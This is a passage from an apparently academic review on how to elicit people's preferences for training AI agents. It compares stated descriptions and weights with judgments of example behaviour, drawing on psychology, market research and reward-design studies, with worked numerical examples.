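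Under Christopher Hsee's 1996 evaluability hypothesis, attributes that are hard to judge without a reference point have little influence when a person considers one option alone, and more when two options are side by side. For example, "the robot explored 60% of the house" means little to most people, but it looks poor next to a run that explored 90%. People can even prefer one option when they judge each alone and the other when they compare the two.

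Evaluability is often a good reason to ask for comparisons, but it isn't a reason to prefer examples to descriptions. Someone who reads "60% explored with no bumps, or 90% explored with two" can compare the two options without seeing either, while someone who rates a single clip has no second run to compare it with.

Imagining an option can change a person's preference for it. In *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error*, Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues (2025) asked 49 people to name acquaintances and rate how much they liked them, then selected acquaintances about whom each participant felt neutral. On each of 96 trials, the participant chose between two of these acquaintances, trying to pick the one with the more pleasant imagined encounter. They then spent eight seconds imagining a scene the researchers supplied, such as the acquaintance wishing them a happy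 birthday or returning their bike broken. For some acquaintances 80% of the scenes were pleasant, and for others 30%.

Participants came to choose the acquaintances with the pleasanter scenes, as the task required. They also liked these acquaintances more afterwards, in ratings made outside the task, although nothing had happened between them. Their liking for the acquaintances with fewer pleasant scenes didn't change.

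A simple learning rule fitted the choices best. If Q is the current value of an acquaintance and r is 1 for an encounter the participant found pleasant and 0 otherwise, then after each imagined encounter

new Q = Q + α(r − Q)

where α, between 0 and 1, is how fast the person learns. The value starts at 0.5. With α at 0.2, one pleasant scene raises it to 0.6 and another to 0.68. The difference r − Q is called a prediction error, and researchers normally use the same rule for learning from real rewards. Brain scans supported the comparison, because activity in the ventral striatum, a region associated with learning from real rewards, followed the prediction errors from the imagined scenes.

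*Imagine Before You Decide* found that imagining an option made people slightly more likely to choose it, including in experiments where they had initially liked the options equally.

Asking an owner to picture a careful search before describing what they want could therefore make them favour careful searches. The designer may then mistake a preference partly created by the question for one the owner already had. The size of this effect for robots is unknown, since the participants in Dabas and colleagues' experiment imagined people they knew, and did so dozens of times. If people learn from imagined and real events in much the same way, a long session of judging recorded clips could also change what they like.

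### Knowing the reasons for one's own choices

Even an owner with a settled preference may not know what produces it. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson raised the classic version of this doubt in a 1977 paper. According to *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), they argued that people may be largely unaware of the factors behind most of their choices and may mostly infer their explanations afterwards. If so, an owner who says that safety has a weight of 0.7 is guessing, and a system would do better to infer the weight from the owner's choices.

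Morris and colleagues tested this in five studies with 1,144 people. In the main task, each person made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes. Some people chose between imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Others chose between real films and then had to watch the trailer for one of their choices. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they thought they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting models to the choices.

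The reported and estimated weights agreed closely. The average correlation within a person was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Around half the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report. When people who used only one attribute were excluded from all three studies, the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average error in a weight was 0.12 or 0.13 for homes and 0.21 for films.

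An error of that size often wouldn't matter. Suppose the midnight owner really gives safety a weight of 0.7 and time 0, but reports 0.57 and 0.13. With the earlier scores for the two runs, the careful one still wins by 4.17 to 1.69. The system would choose the wrong run only when the totals were closer.

Morris and colleagues tested whether participants could have inferred their weights just by looking back at their choices, as an outsider could. They showed all of a participant's choices to an observer, whom they paid for accuracy. Observers estimated the weights less accurately than the participants did, which suggests that some of the participants' knowledge came from introspection. Participants also did better than a sample of decision scientists had predicted.

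Morris and colleagues argue that some earlier studies underestimated people because they assumed everyone adds up weighted attributes. Only 40% of their participants chose that way. The rest used shortcuts, such as going by a single attribute. People were much less accurate about which shortcuts they had used than about their weights, though still better than chance. Both methods can therefore go wrong. An owner may report the right weights but not combine them in a weighted sum, and a system that fits a weighted sum to the owner's choices would then misrepresent how the owner chooses.

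These results are strong evidence against the general claim that people can't report their trade-offs. They are weaker evidence about how well someone can write a description from scratch, because the researchers had already listed the attributes, whereas an owner may forget to mention rugs. Participants also reported their weights just after making 100 choices, which may have helped them notice what they cared about. Like a test on held-out choices, this test treats the choices as correct, so any report that differs from them counts as wrong.

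### Rare events

For rare events, the laboratory evidence favours descriptions over examples. Psychologists have compared two ways of learning about a gamble. Some people read a description, such as "a win of $4 with a probability of 80%, otherwise nothing". Others see two boxes with unknown contents and draw from each as often as they like before making one choice that counts. The two groups choose differently between the same gambles, a result known as the description-experience gap.

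Ralph Hertwig and colleagues reported an example in 2004. The table shows the share of people who chose each gamble over a sure gain or loss of 3.

| Gamble | Rare event | Took the gamble after reading a description | Took the gamble after drawing samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Losing nothing | 72% | 44% |
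| 10% chance of losing 32 | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |

The gamble in the last row is most like a robot that usually works well but occasionally does serious damage. It loses 3.2 on average, slightly more than the certain loss. Most readers avoided it, while most samplers accepted it. In all four rows, samplers chose as if they gave the rare event less weight than readers did.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average gap was 9.7 percentage points by one measure and 13.4 by another. It was about 20 points when one option was certain, as in the table. When both options were risky, the gap nearly vanished on the first measure and shrank considerably on the second. Rarer events produced larger gaps, but only when one option was certain.

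The biggest cause of the gap was that people drew too few samples, a median of 20 from the two boxes together. In 36% of cases they never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. But small samples don't explain the whole gap, because Wulff and colleagues still found one among choices where people had seen outcomes at close to their true frequencies. Some researchers suspected that people rely too much on the latest draws, but only 10 of the 21 studies that checked found this.

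Small samples can also make choices look more reliable than they are. They tend to exaggerate the difference between options, which makes the decision easier. People chose the option with the higher average in their own sample 66% of the time when they had seen every possible outcome, and 89% of the time when they had missed one. People could therefore score highest on a consistency test when they know least about the gamble.

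Rarer failures are even harder to estimate from a sample of runs. If a failure happens in a share p of runs, the chance that n independent runs contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure in 1% of runs, 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of people who watch 20 runs will see none. Another 17% will see exactly one, which makes the risk look like 5%. Nobody can observe a rate of 1% in 20 runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, a person has to watch 299 runs, which takes more than three hours at 40 seconds each.

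Suppose one robot always takes 40 seconds to find the glasses, and another takes 25 seconds but breaks a vase in 1% of runs. If the owner considers a broken vase as bad as an hour's delay, using the faster robot is equivalent to an average delay of 61 seconds (25 plus 1% of 3,600), so the owner should prefer the slower one. But after watching 20 runs of each, 82% of such owners will have seen no breakage and will have good reason to choose the faster robot. They could instead have said "never risk a vase to save time", a rule that would apply however rarely the danger came up.

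Descriptions cause a different error, because people who read probabilities tend to choose as if rare events were more likely than stated. An owner told about the 1% risk might reject a robot that was worth having. A description can also warn of a danger only if someone knows about it, and people may not think of it because they tend to imagine plans going well.

How much of the gap carries over to reward learning depends on what people judge. If they compare whole policies by watching sample runs, they face nearly the same task as the people drawing from boxes. If they judge single trajectories, they only need to say how bad a broken vase is, because the agent can learn during training how often its actions break one. How often breakages appear in the clips then matters much less, but there must be at least one. A system that synthesises trajectories can include one deliberately.

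### From laboratory tasks to agents

None of these experiments asked people both to describe how an agent should behave and to judge recordings of its behaviour. They used gambles, homes, films, acquaintances and small grids, usually with the relevant features already laid out. In the gambling studies, the researchers wrote the descriptions, so these were complete and correct, whereas an owner's instructions to a robot may be incomplete or wrong. The results make some errors more plausible, such as losing track of two moving things or overlooking a failure that never appeared on screen, but they don't show how often such errors would change what a trained agent does. Measuring that requires people to use both methods on the same agent.

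## Stated weights against judged cases in markets and allocation

Market researchers have long used both methods with the same people, though to study products rather than agents. They can ask buyers how much they care about each feature, or show them whole products and infer this from their reactions. Decision analysts, who help organisations choose between options with several attributes, can use the same two methods. John and Edwards (1978) called estimating the attributes' weights the most difficult part of applying these analysts' models, and sorted the techniques into direct estimation and indirect estimation from judgments of whole options.

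### Two ways of finding a weight

Market researchers call the indirect approach conjoint analysis and the direct one the self-explicated method. Suppose a student is choosing an apartment and cares only about the walk to class and the monthly rent. In conjoint analysis, the student reads four cards, each describing one apartment, and rates from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to rent each one.

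| | Rent $225 | Rent $540 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-minute walk | 95 | 40 |
| 30-minute walk | 60 | 5 |

The shorter walk adds 35 points at either rent, and the lower rent adds 55 points with either walk. Rent therefore accounts for 55 of the combined 90 points, or 61%. Real ratings are less consistent, so researchers use regression to find the values that best fit them.

In the self-explicated method, the student rates each walk and each rent from 0 to 10, then splits 100 points between the two attributes. Suppose rent gets 60 points and the walk 40, and the student rates a rent of $360 at 7. The value of that rent is then 60 × 7/10, or 42. In general, the value of level k of attribute j is

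P(j, k) = W(j) × D(j, k) / 10

where W is the importance of the attribute and D is the desirability of the level. An apartment with a 10-minute walk at $360 totals 82, while one with a 30-minute walk at $225 totals 60. The researcher predicts that the student will take the first.

Asking how important an attribute is makes sense only for a stated range. If every apartment cost between $350 and $370, the same student would hardly care about rent. Careful questionnaire designers therefore ask how much it is worth to go from the worst level of an attribute to the best. Similarly, a robot's owner can't sensibly give safety a weight of 0.7 without knowing how much the robot's runs differ in safety.

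### Apartments, cameras and laptops

Green and Helsen (1989), in *Cross-Validation Assessment of Alternatives to Individual-Level Conjoint Analysis*, had 99 business students evaluate apartments using both methods. The apartments varied on six attributes: walking time, noise, safety, condition, size and rent. Each student answered the direct questions first, then rated 18 apartment cards, then rated 16 new cards in two sets of eight. Green and Helsen used each method to predict the student's favourite in each new set. A random guess would be right 12.5% of the time.

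For 45 of the students, rent was unrelated to quality on the 18 cards they rated. Stated weights predicted their favourite apartment 62.2% of the time and conjoint analysis 62.3%. The other 54 students rated cards on which better apartments tended to cost more. For them, stated weights were right 63.9% of the time and conjoint analysis 54.7%, a difference of about ten predictions out of 108 that wasn't statistically significant.

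A tie is a good result for the direct questions, because the test favoured conjoint analysis. The students judged the new cards on the same scale as the 18 cards used to estimate their preferences in the conjoint analysis. Green and Helsen also had no obvious reason to favour the direct questions, since they had set out to test two refinements of conjoint analysis.

Sattler and Hensel-Börner (2003), in *A Comparison of Conjoint Measurement with Self-Explicated Approaches*, write that empirical studies have often failed to show the expected superiority of conjoint analysis over direct questions. They doubt that conjoint analysis is worth using where it isn't clearly more valid, since direct questions take less time and money.

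Six attributes fit on a card, but products such as cameras have many more, and people struggle to weigh them all at once. A common solution mixes stated weights with judged cases. People rate the importance of each attribute, then compare products described by only two or three attributes, such as a sharper camera at $400 and a less sharp one at $200. Netzer and Srinivasan (2011), in *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences*, tested two such mixtures against a purely direct method of their own.

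In their method, people rate the levels of each attribute, rank the attributes by importance, and then split 100 points between two attributes at a time. A split of 75 to 25 means the first attribute matters three times as much as the second. With 12 attributes there are 66 possible pairs, so a computer chooses which to ask about.

The method starts with the attributes the person ranked first, middle and last. It assumes that the importance of the others falls in equal steps between those three, then finds the gap where this assumption could be most wrong. The largest possible total error in a gap is the difference in importance between its two ends, multiplied by half the number of attributes in between.

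One participant's first answers gave resolution an importance of 21.36, battery life 8.48 and video clips 0.70. Four attributes lay between resolution and battery life, so the error in that range could reach 12.88 × 4/2, or about 26. Five lay between battery life and video clips, so the error there could reach 7.78 × 5/2, or about 19. Because the first range had the larger possible error, the computer asked the participant to compare price, which was in the middle of that range, with both resolution and battery life. One comparison would have been enough to place price, and the second showed whether the answers were consistent.

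The 151 people in the camera study each ranked two sets of four cameras, and the 189 in the laptop study each ranked four sets of four laptops. These rankings were the held-out choices. The table shows how often each method predicted the person's favourite.

| Method | Cameras (12 attributes) | Laptops (14 attributes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking, then point splits chosen by computer | 61% | 54% |
| Point splits between a fixed set of pairs, no ranking | not tested | 46% |
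| Plain importance ratings | 45% | not tested |
| Ratings plus partial products (adaptive conjoint analysis) | 40% | 46% |
| Ratings plus partial products (fast polyhedral method) | 44% | not tested |
| Random guess | 25% | 25% |

In the camera study, the people who gave the plain ratings then made 21 comparisons of partial products. These comparisons didn't improve the predictions, which agrees with an earlier finding of Srinivasan's. The new method did clearly better than the rest. Its lead was smaller for laptops. When Netzer and Srinivasan re-estimated the weights with a technique that pools information across people, the lead shrank to 55% against 51%, a difference that could be due to chance.

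Netzer and Srinivasan were testing their own method, mostly on students. They didn't test conjoint analysis with complete products, so their results don't show how it would compare with direct questions about 12 attributes. Participants also ranked cameras on a list without spending money on one. Netzer and Srinivasan mention a study of MBA students' actual job choices that compared splitting a fixed number of points with adaptive conjoint analysis. Its result was consistent with the laptop study, where the two methods did about equally well.

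### Why direct questions held up

Part of the explanation is that Green and Helsen's regression had to estimate 13 numbers per student from only 18 ratings. The apartments varied on six attributes with three levels each, which required two numbers per attribute and a baseline. A couple of careless ratings could shift those estimates a good deal. In the direct method, students instead answered questions about each level and each attribute.

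The wording of the direct questions also mattered. People asked to rate importance tend to say that everything is important, which the question allows. In the camera study, the weights from plain ratings were much more alike than those from the new method, with a spread of 0.40 times the average compared with 0.85. Asking people to split points between attributes forces a trade-off, because giving more points to one leaves fewer for the rest.

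Netzer and Srinivasan checked whether the only problem with the ratings was that they produced weights too close together. They widened the differences by raising each weight to a power and rescaling, but the plain ratings predicted best without this adjustment. This suggests that the forced trade-offs also changed which attributes received the most weight. Much of the new method's accuracy came from the ranking. With the ranking and just one question splitting points between the top and bottom attributes, the method predicted 52% of favourites, and five such questions were enough to reach 61%.

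This complicates the usual argument for pairwise comparisons of trajectories. Christiano and colleagues found it easier to get consistent answers from comparisons than from scores, but Netzer and Srinivasan's participants also did better when they compared attributes. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having to make a trade-off, whatever the person is comparing. An experiment that tested comparisons between clips against importance ratings would confound this effect with the effect of judging clips instead of attributes. A fairer experiment would replace the ratings with a task in which the owner splits 100 points between avoiding bumps and saving time.

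The participants also seemed to know their own weights fairly well. On average, only about 2 of their 18 point splits contradicted their ranking of the attributes, and most of those came late in the survey, when the attributes were close in importance. This consistency doesn't prove that they knew their weights, but the weights also predicted choices. Morris and colleagues likewise found that people could report their weights when the attributes were in front of them.

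### What people find easy to use

A more accurate questionnaire is of little use if people dislike it. A 2006 study by Aloysius and colleagues found that people were less willing to accept decision-support software when it made them choose explicitly between attributes. They felt more conflict and thought the software less accurate. Netzer and Srinivasan's participants, however, enjoyed splitting points more than comparing partial products in adaptive conjoint analysis, although they found the latter clearer. Both methods took about 15 minutes.

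Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012), in *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation*, compared eight ways of expressing preferences about holidays. Each of the 27 possible holidays combined one of three locations, one of three types of accommodation and one of three types of activity. The 32 participants, mostly students and researchers in information technology, tried all eight methods. They rated sorting cards for all 27 holidays as the most work, and liked it least.

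The closest comparison was between rating nine complete holidays and rating the nine possible values, such as "Alps" or "camping". Participants rated the effort at 2.8 for holidays and 1.9 for values on a seven-point scale. The researchers then used each set of ratings to rank the same nine holidays and asked participants how good the rankings were. The average scores were nearly equal, at 6.2 for the ranking from whole holidays and 6.0 for the ranking from separate values.

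This result is impressive for the separate values because the first list only repeated what people had said about those nine holidays, while the second estimated each holiday's appeal by adding up its parts. The ratings of values could also have ranked the 18 holidays that nobody had rated.

Adding up separate scores for each property fails when the value of one property depends on another. Someone might love camping in Scandinavia but hate it on a city trip, and no single weight for camping can express that. In another task, participants started from a random holiday and changed one property at a time until they reached the best, then did the same to find the worst. If each property counted separately, the best and worst holidays would normally differ in all three, but for 34% of participants they had at least one value in common. Pommeranz and colleagues take this as a sign that some preferences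 depend on each other, though some of these participants may not have cared about one of the properties, which would produce the same result.

A person could explain the camping preference in a sentence. A system could also learn it from the person's judgments of whole holidays, but only if its model allows for combinations of properties. The participants found judging whole holidays harder and less intuitive than ordering the values of each property.

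People also volunteer less about examples that mean little to them. In a second study, 41 people gave feedback on songs and pictures of celebrities. They could stop after a thumbs up or down, or continue through three more detailed kinds of response. They went furthest with items they liked, stopped sooner with those they disliked, and stopped soonest when they had no opinion. Someone who has never owned a robot may similarly have little to say about a recording of one.

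In the third study, eight people tried four interfaces for entering job preferences. They particularly valued seeing how changing the stated preferences affected the job offers. When they split into two groups to design their own interfaces, both groups combined the person's underlying interests, stated preferences and matching offers, so both wanted to describe preferences and look at examples. However, the participants were entering the preferences of a fictional 35-year-old father, so their reactions can't show which interface would most accurately capture a person's own wishes.

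### Shortcuts in allocating kidneys

Even when the weights are known, allocation requires a rule for combining the attributes. Conjoint models usually add up the weighted attributes, and so do most systems that learn from comparisons. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* that people deciding who should get a kidney often do something else. They draw on an earlier interview study in which participants compared patients. Some participants used thresholds, considering whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others tallied, counting the features that favoured each patient and ignoring the size of the differences.

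Suppose two patients differ only in their number of dependents: one has one and the other has four. Someone who considers only whether a patient has any dependents will be indifferent between them. But if a model that adds up weighted features has learned a weight of 1 per dependent, the patients' scores differ by 3, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts a 95% chance that the person picks the patient with four.

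Cousins and colleagues instead model the decision in two stages. First, the person may edit each feature by ignoring it, cutting it at a threshold or reducing the effect of high values. Then they combine the resulting features, for example by tallying them or by adding them up and applying the Bradley-Terry formula. In the example, editing turns both one and four dependents into "has dependents", so the difference disappears and the prediction becomes 50%.

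The way someone edits one feature may also depend on another, just as someone may like camping only in Scandinavia. Allowing for this multiplies the number of editing rules to learn, so in their simulations Cousins and colleagues let the rules depend on only one other feature. They report that their models predict kidney decisions at least as accurately as earlier models. They also want the models to be readable, because a neural network might learn the threshold without making it visible. They argue that in fields such as health care, people often expect an AI system to justify its decisions as a person would.

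A participant can state a threshold in a few words, whereas a system given only choices needs comparisons on both sides of it. A test on held-out choices doesn't measure this advantage of description. The researchers looked for thresholds and tallying partly because interviewees had described how they decided. Such accounts need checking, since Morris and colleagues found that people report their shortcuts less accurately than their weights. But Flanigan and Si suggest that the accounts could still help a system interpret comparisons.

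It is also unclear whether a system should copy the shortcuts at all. People use them partly to save effort, which a computer allocating kidneys doesn't need to do. A participant who tallied features to get through a list of comparisons might strongly object if a hospital adopted tallying as policy, but their choices alone wouldn't reveal that objection. Flanigan and Si proved that comparisons of two patients also can't reveal every wish about how a hospital shares out kidneys overall.

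### From products to behaviour

As in the laboratory experiments, the researchers had listed the attributes beforehand. Netzer and Srinivasan even ran a preliminary test to find the 12 camera features that mattered most to participants. Someone describing how a robot should behave has to identify the important features alone, and that is a large part of the task. An owner who forgets to mention noise may still choose the quieter of two recordings.

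The attributes were also written out, so people could read the rent on a card, whereas someone watching a robot has to notice that it passed close to a vase. People judged descriptions of the products without visiting the apartments or handling the cameras, so these studies couldn't detect any benefit from seeing the real thing. They give good reason to doubt that inferring weights from whole cases is better in general, but they don't compare watching behaviour with imagining it.

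People can also foresee the consequences of a weight more easily when they are choosing products. A buyer uses weights to choose among four existing cameras, and someone who gives price 60 points has a fair idea of what a cheap camera is like. A robot uses its weights to choose among everything it can do, including behaviour its owner has never thought of. An owner who sincerely gives safety a weight of 0.7 may not expect the robot to stand still whenever the cat is in the room.

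## Studies where people stated what they wanted and then saw the behaviour

To test whether people can foresee what their descriptions lead to, researchers can have them write one, show them the resulting behaviour and see whether they change their minds. An owner who gave safety a weight of 0.7 could watch the robot freeze in front of the cat, then decide whether to keep that weight. Some researchers have run versions of this test with participants' own wishes, while others have given participants a goal and studied how well they turned it into a reward.

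### Traffic rules for a warehouse robot

In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020) asked 31 people to write traffic rules for a robot that carries materials around a simulated industrial site. Participants saw a map with loading docks, storage, an assembly line and areas busy with pedestrians. They drew one-way and two-way roads, zones to avoid and zones with a speed limit on the map. They knew that the robot would avoid obstacles anyway, and could draw as many rules as they liked. They drew 21 on average, ranging from 10 to 38.

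A computer then planned routes that followed every rule wherever possible. In each of up to 20 rounds, it showed the participant two routes for the same job, the best so far and an alternative, and the participant picked one. If they picked the alternative, it became the new best route.

The system learned from these choices in much the same way as from the choices about bumps. It assumed that each rule had a hidden weight, measured in seconds, and that people preferred the route with the lower cost:

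cost = travel time + Σ (weight of a rule × number of map segments where the route breaks it)

Following a marked road lowered the cost instead. If a participant let the robot cross one segment of an avoidance zone to save 30 seconds, the system inferred that keeping the robot out of that segment was worth less than 30 seconds to them. The system started with the strictest possible weights and, after the last choice, kept the strictest ones that fitted the participant's choices.

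Thirty of the 31 participants picked an alternative at least once. On average, they did so in 44% of rounds, and they abandoned the original route for 62% of the jobs they saw. Some of these alternatives broke a rule, while others may only have made less use of the marked roads. Jobs took 1.81 times as long under the original rules as they would have with no rules, and 1.55 times as long after the participants' choices. Wilde and colleagues conclude that people hadn't realised how much their rules would slow the robot.

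The figure of 30 out of 31 is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who wanted every rule kept but clicked on the wrong route 10% of the time would have an 88% chance of picking at least one alternative in 20 rounds. But occasional slips can't explain a rate of 44%, so participants did accept many routes that differed from their drawings.

It is less clear whether the participants changed their minds. The instructions described the rules as "meant to guide the robot's behavior" and a zone to avoid as a place where robot traffic was undesired, but the computer initially treated such zones as nearly forbidden. A participant who drew one and then let the robot cut through it to save half a minute may have wanted that all along. Wilde and colleagues didn't ask how many seconds each rule was worth, to spare participants the effort, although Netzer and Srinivasan's camera buyers handled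 similar questions well. The study therefore compares choices with a strict reading of an incomplete description, and a fuller description might have done better.

The choices also relied partly on descriptions. Next to the map, the screen listed each route's duration and the restrictions it broke, so a participant could have chosen by reading "90 seconds, no rules broken" and "60 seconds, enters zone 3" without looking at the routes. The map showed the routes only as lines, so participants did not see a robot driving past pedestrians.

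The robot's greater speed also doesn't show that participants got more of what they wanted. The system could only relax rules, not add or tighten them, and relaxed rules usually allow shorter routes. Almost half the participants said they would have liked to change their rules during the choices, which the interface didn't allow. On average, participants rated how well they had specified the robot's behaviour between 7.5 and 7.9 out of 10 both before and after the choices, so they didn't seem to notice much improvement. The robot's movements also became less predictable, which Wilde and colleagues acknowledge isn't always desirable.

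The choices also had faults. At least four participants gave answers that no set of weights could explain. Some rejected a route because it broke both an important rule and a minor one, although they would have let the robot break the minor one. They could have explained this in a sentence, but the system learned only that they had rejected the route.

Ten participants had used the system once before. Their original rules varied less in how much they slowed the robot, and the choices saved them less time. Newcomers who drew more rules accepted more alternatives, but the experienced users showed no such pattern. Wilde and colleagues infer that experienced users understood the effects of their rules better. If so, a single session may have taught them to write better descriptions, but they weren't randomly assigned to that experience and may have differed from the newcomers in other ways.

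### Why people change their answers

Suppose a participant draws a zone to avoid around a busy crossing, then picks a route through it. They may still dislike robots at the crossing as much as before, but have learned that the detour takes two minutes. If so, a sentence giving the extra time might have changed their answer just as effectively as a picture of the route.

Participants may also have drawn the zone wrongly, for example by making it too large, and noticed only when they saw the route. They might have caught the mistake just by rereading the rules. Wilde and colleagues had no comparison group that reread its rules without seeing routes, so they can't separate the effect of seeing behaviour from the effect of a second look.

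Another possibility is anchoring, in which the options or numbers people see first influence their later judgments. The system searched for the alternatives that would save the most time and showed that time in seconds, but it gave no number for the danger to pedestrians. Seeing the two times side by side may also have led participants to give time more weight, as Hsee's evaluability hypothesis predicts. A participant might therefore accept the shorter route on this screen and regret it in a real warehouse.

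Participants' rules also became more alike in their effect on travel time, with the standard deviation of the time ratio falling from 0.43 to 0.22. This may be because people want similar things once they understand the consequences. But the system also pushed everyone in the same direction, and those whose rules slowed the robot most had the most room to improve, which could have made the rules more alike even if participants wanted different things.

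A better experiment would randomly assign people to reread their rules, to read how long each job would take, or to read the durations and see the routes. All three groups would then redraw their rules and, a week later, choose between robots that followed the old and new versions. If reading the durations alone improved the rules as much as seeing the routes too, people would need to know the consequences of their rules but wouldn't need to see them on a map.

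### The driving style people think they have

People sometimes describe what they want by referring to something familiar, as in "drive the way I do". In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), 15 students drove through 14 traffic situations in a simulator. In a later session, they rode as passengers in four simulated self-driving cars. One copied their own driving, one copied another participant's, one was aggressive and one was defensive. The researchers didn't tell the students that one car copied their driving, and they changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that the students wouldn't recognise it.

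Overall, participants preferred a more defensive driving style than their own, although the difference was clear in only two of the four tests. In each test, 80% to 93% of them gave their top rating to the car they thought drove most like them, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which car that was. On a score of defensiveness, the style people preferred correlated at 0.86 with the style they thought was their own. That perceived style correlated at only 0.40 with how they had actually driven. One participant, riding in the car that copied them, complained that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

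A car that copied its owner's recorded driving would often disappoint the owner, even if they had asked it to drive the way they do, because they may have meant the way they think they drive. A system that accounted for the difference might learn something useful from the request.

Basu and colleagues didn't ask participants before the rides which driving style they would prefer, so the study doesn't show how well people can predict what they will like. After each ride, participants rated both how much they liked the car and how similar its driving was to their own. Some may have liked a car first and then decided that it drove like them. Participants also had only four styles to choose from, and the simulator gave no sensation of movement.

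### Rewards written by experts

Engineers usually watch an agent's behaviour while writing its reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight research teams who described their process had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the learned driving satisfied them. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. So a finished reward is often a description that its author has corrected after seeing examples.

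Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid world. The agent had to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It could eat only at the food, and only when it wasn't thirsty. At each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and the water was in a different corner from the food. Participants set four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They could train an agent, look at the outcome and revise the rewards, and they tried 4.1 different reward functions on average.

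Even so, 53% submitted a reward under which the best strategy failed to achieve the goal in at least one layout. Of the rewards, 83% worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but 47% worked when food and water were in opposite corners. The layout changed at random with each new agent, so a participant could see an agent succeed and keep a reward that would fail in another layout.

The main cause was that participants judged how good each state was by itself (83% did) and neglected how rewards add up over time. One participant gave the agent a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water and the agent becomes thirsty after ten steps of eating. Walking to the food earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7, eating earns 10 and walking back hungry and thirsty loses 9, for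 a total of 3.7 over 28 steps. If the agent stays at the water for those 28 steps, it earns 0.3 at most of them and loses 1 at about a tenth, for a total of about 4.8, so it does best to keep drinking and never eat.

This is strong evidence that even trained people write bad reward functions, but it isn't evidence that they don't know what they want or can't say it. Booth and colleagues had told the participants the goal in one sentence, and the errors came from turning it into numbers. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have expressed the goal exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from that reward. Yet 97% of participants added rewards meant to guide the agent.

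Seeing results could also mislead participants. Booth and colleagues found that, of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts, 15 had passed over an earlier reward that did much better with at least one standard learning algorithm. People who revise a reward after watching an agent may be adapting it to how that agent learns, which has little to do with what they want. Booth and colleagues didn't ask participants to compare runs, so the study doesn't show whether such comparisons would have produced a better reward.

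### Helping people write rewards

If a reward has to work in several environments, correcting it for one can make it worse for another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) therefore let people write a separate reward for each environment. A system then inferred a common reward from these, using the method Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Inverse Reward Design*.

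In the earlier bump example, the designer wanted the careful run in one room, which requires a penalty above 7.5 seconds per bump, and the fast run in the other, which requires a penalty below 15. If the designer writes a single reward for both rooms, they have to find a penalty between 7.5 and 15. If they write a separate reward for each room, they can use a penalty of 30 in the first and 2 in the second. Neither penalty suits both rooms, but the system can infer the range of 7.5 to 15 from the behaviour they produce.

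Ratner and colleagues first tested the method with 30 people recruited online, who adjusted sliders to set rewards for five small maps. A second study used a robot arm that had to move around a person and fragile objects. Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average, and the gap between the resulting behaviour and the best possible behaviour in new environments was 69.8% smaller. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features, and the two methods did about equally well when every environment contained all of them.

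In the map study, participants saw the route they had to reproduce, so they didn't need to know or imagine what they wanted. They found it hard to choose numbers that would produce that route, and the separate rewards made this easier.

Designers also have to find the environments where their reward fails. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) automates that search by proposing the next environment in which to test a reward. In experiments with simulated designers, this led to better rewards than picking environments at random or those that looked difficult. Some of the most useful environments looked easy. In one, a self-driving car with a flawed reward crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. A designer who imagined only difficult traffic could easily have missed that failure.

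### Scoring a reward against a ranking

A designer can also check a reward without training an agent, by asking whether it ranks recorded runs in the same order as a person does. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this check into a number called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

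P is the number of pairs of runs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The coefficient is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose an owner watches three runs. Run 1 takes 40 seconds with no bumps, run 2 takes 30 seconds with one, and run 3 takes 28 seconds with two. The owner likes run 1 best and run 3 least. A designer tries several penalties per bump and, for each one, ranks the runs by seconds plus penalties, with the lowest total first.

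| Penalty per bump | Totals for runs 1, 2 and 3 | Same order (P) | Opposite order (Q) | Tied by the reward (X) | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 40, 42, 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 seconds | 40, 40, 48 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 8 seconds | 40, 38, 44 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 second | 40, 31, 30 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −1 |

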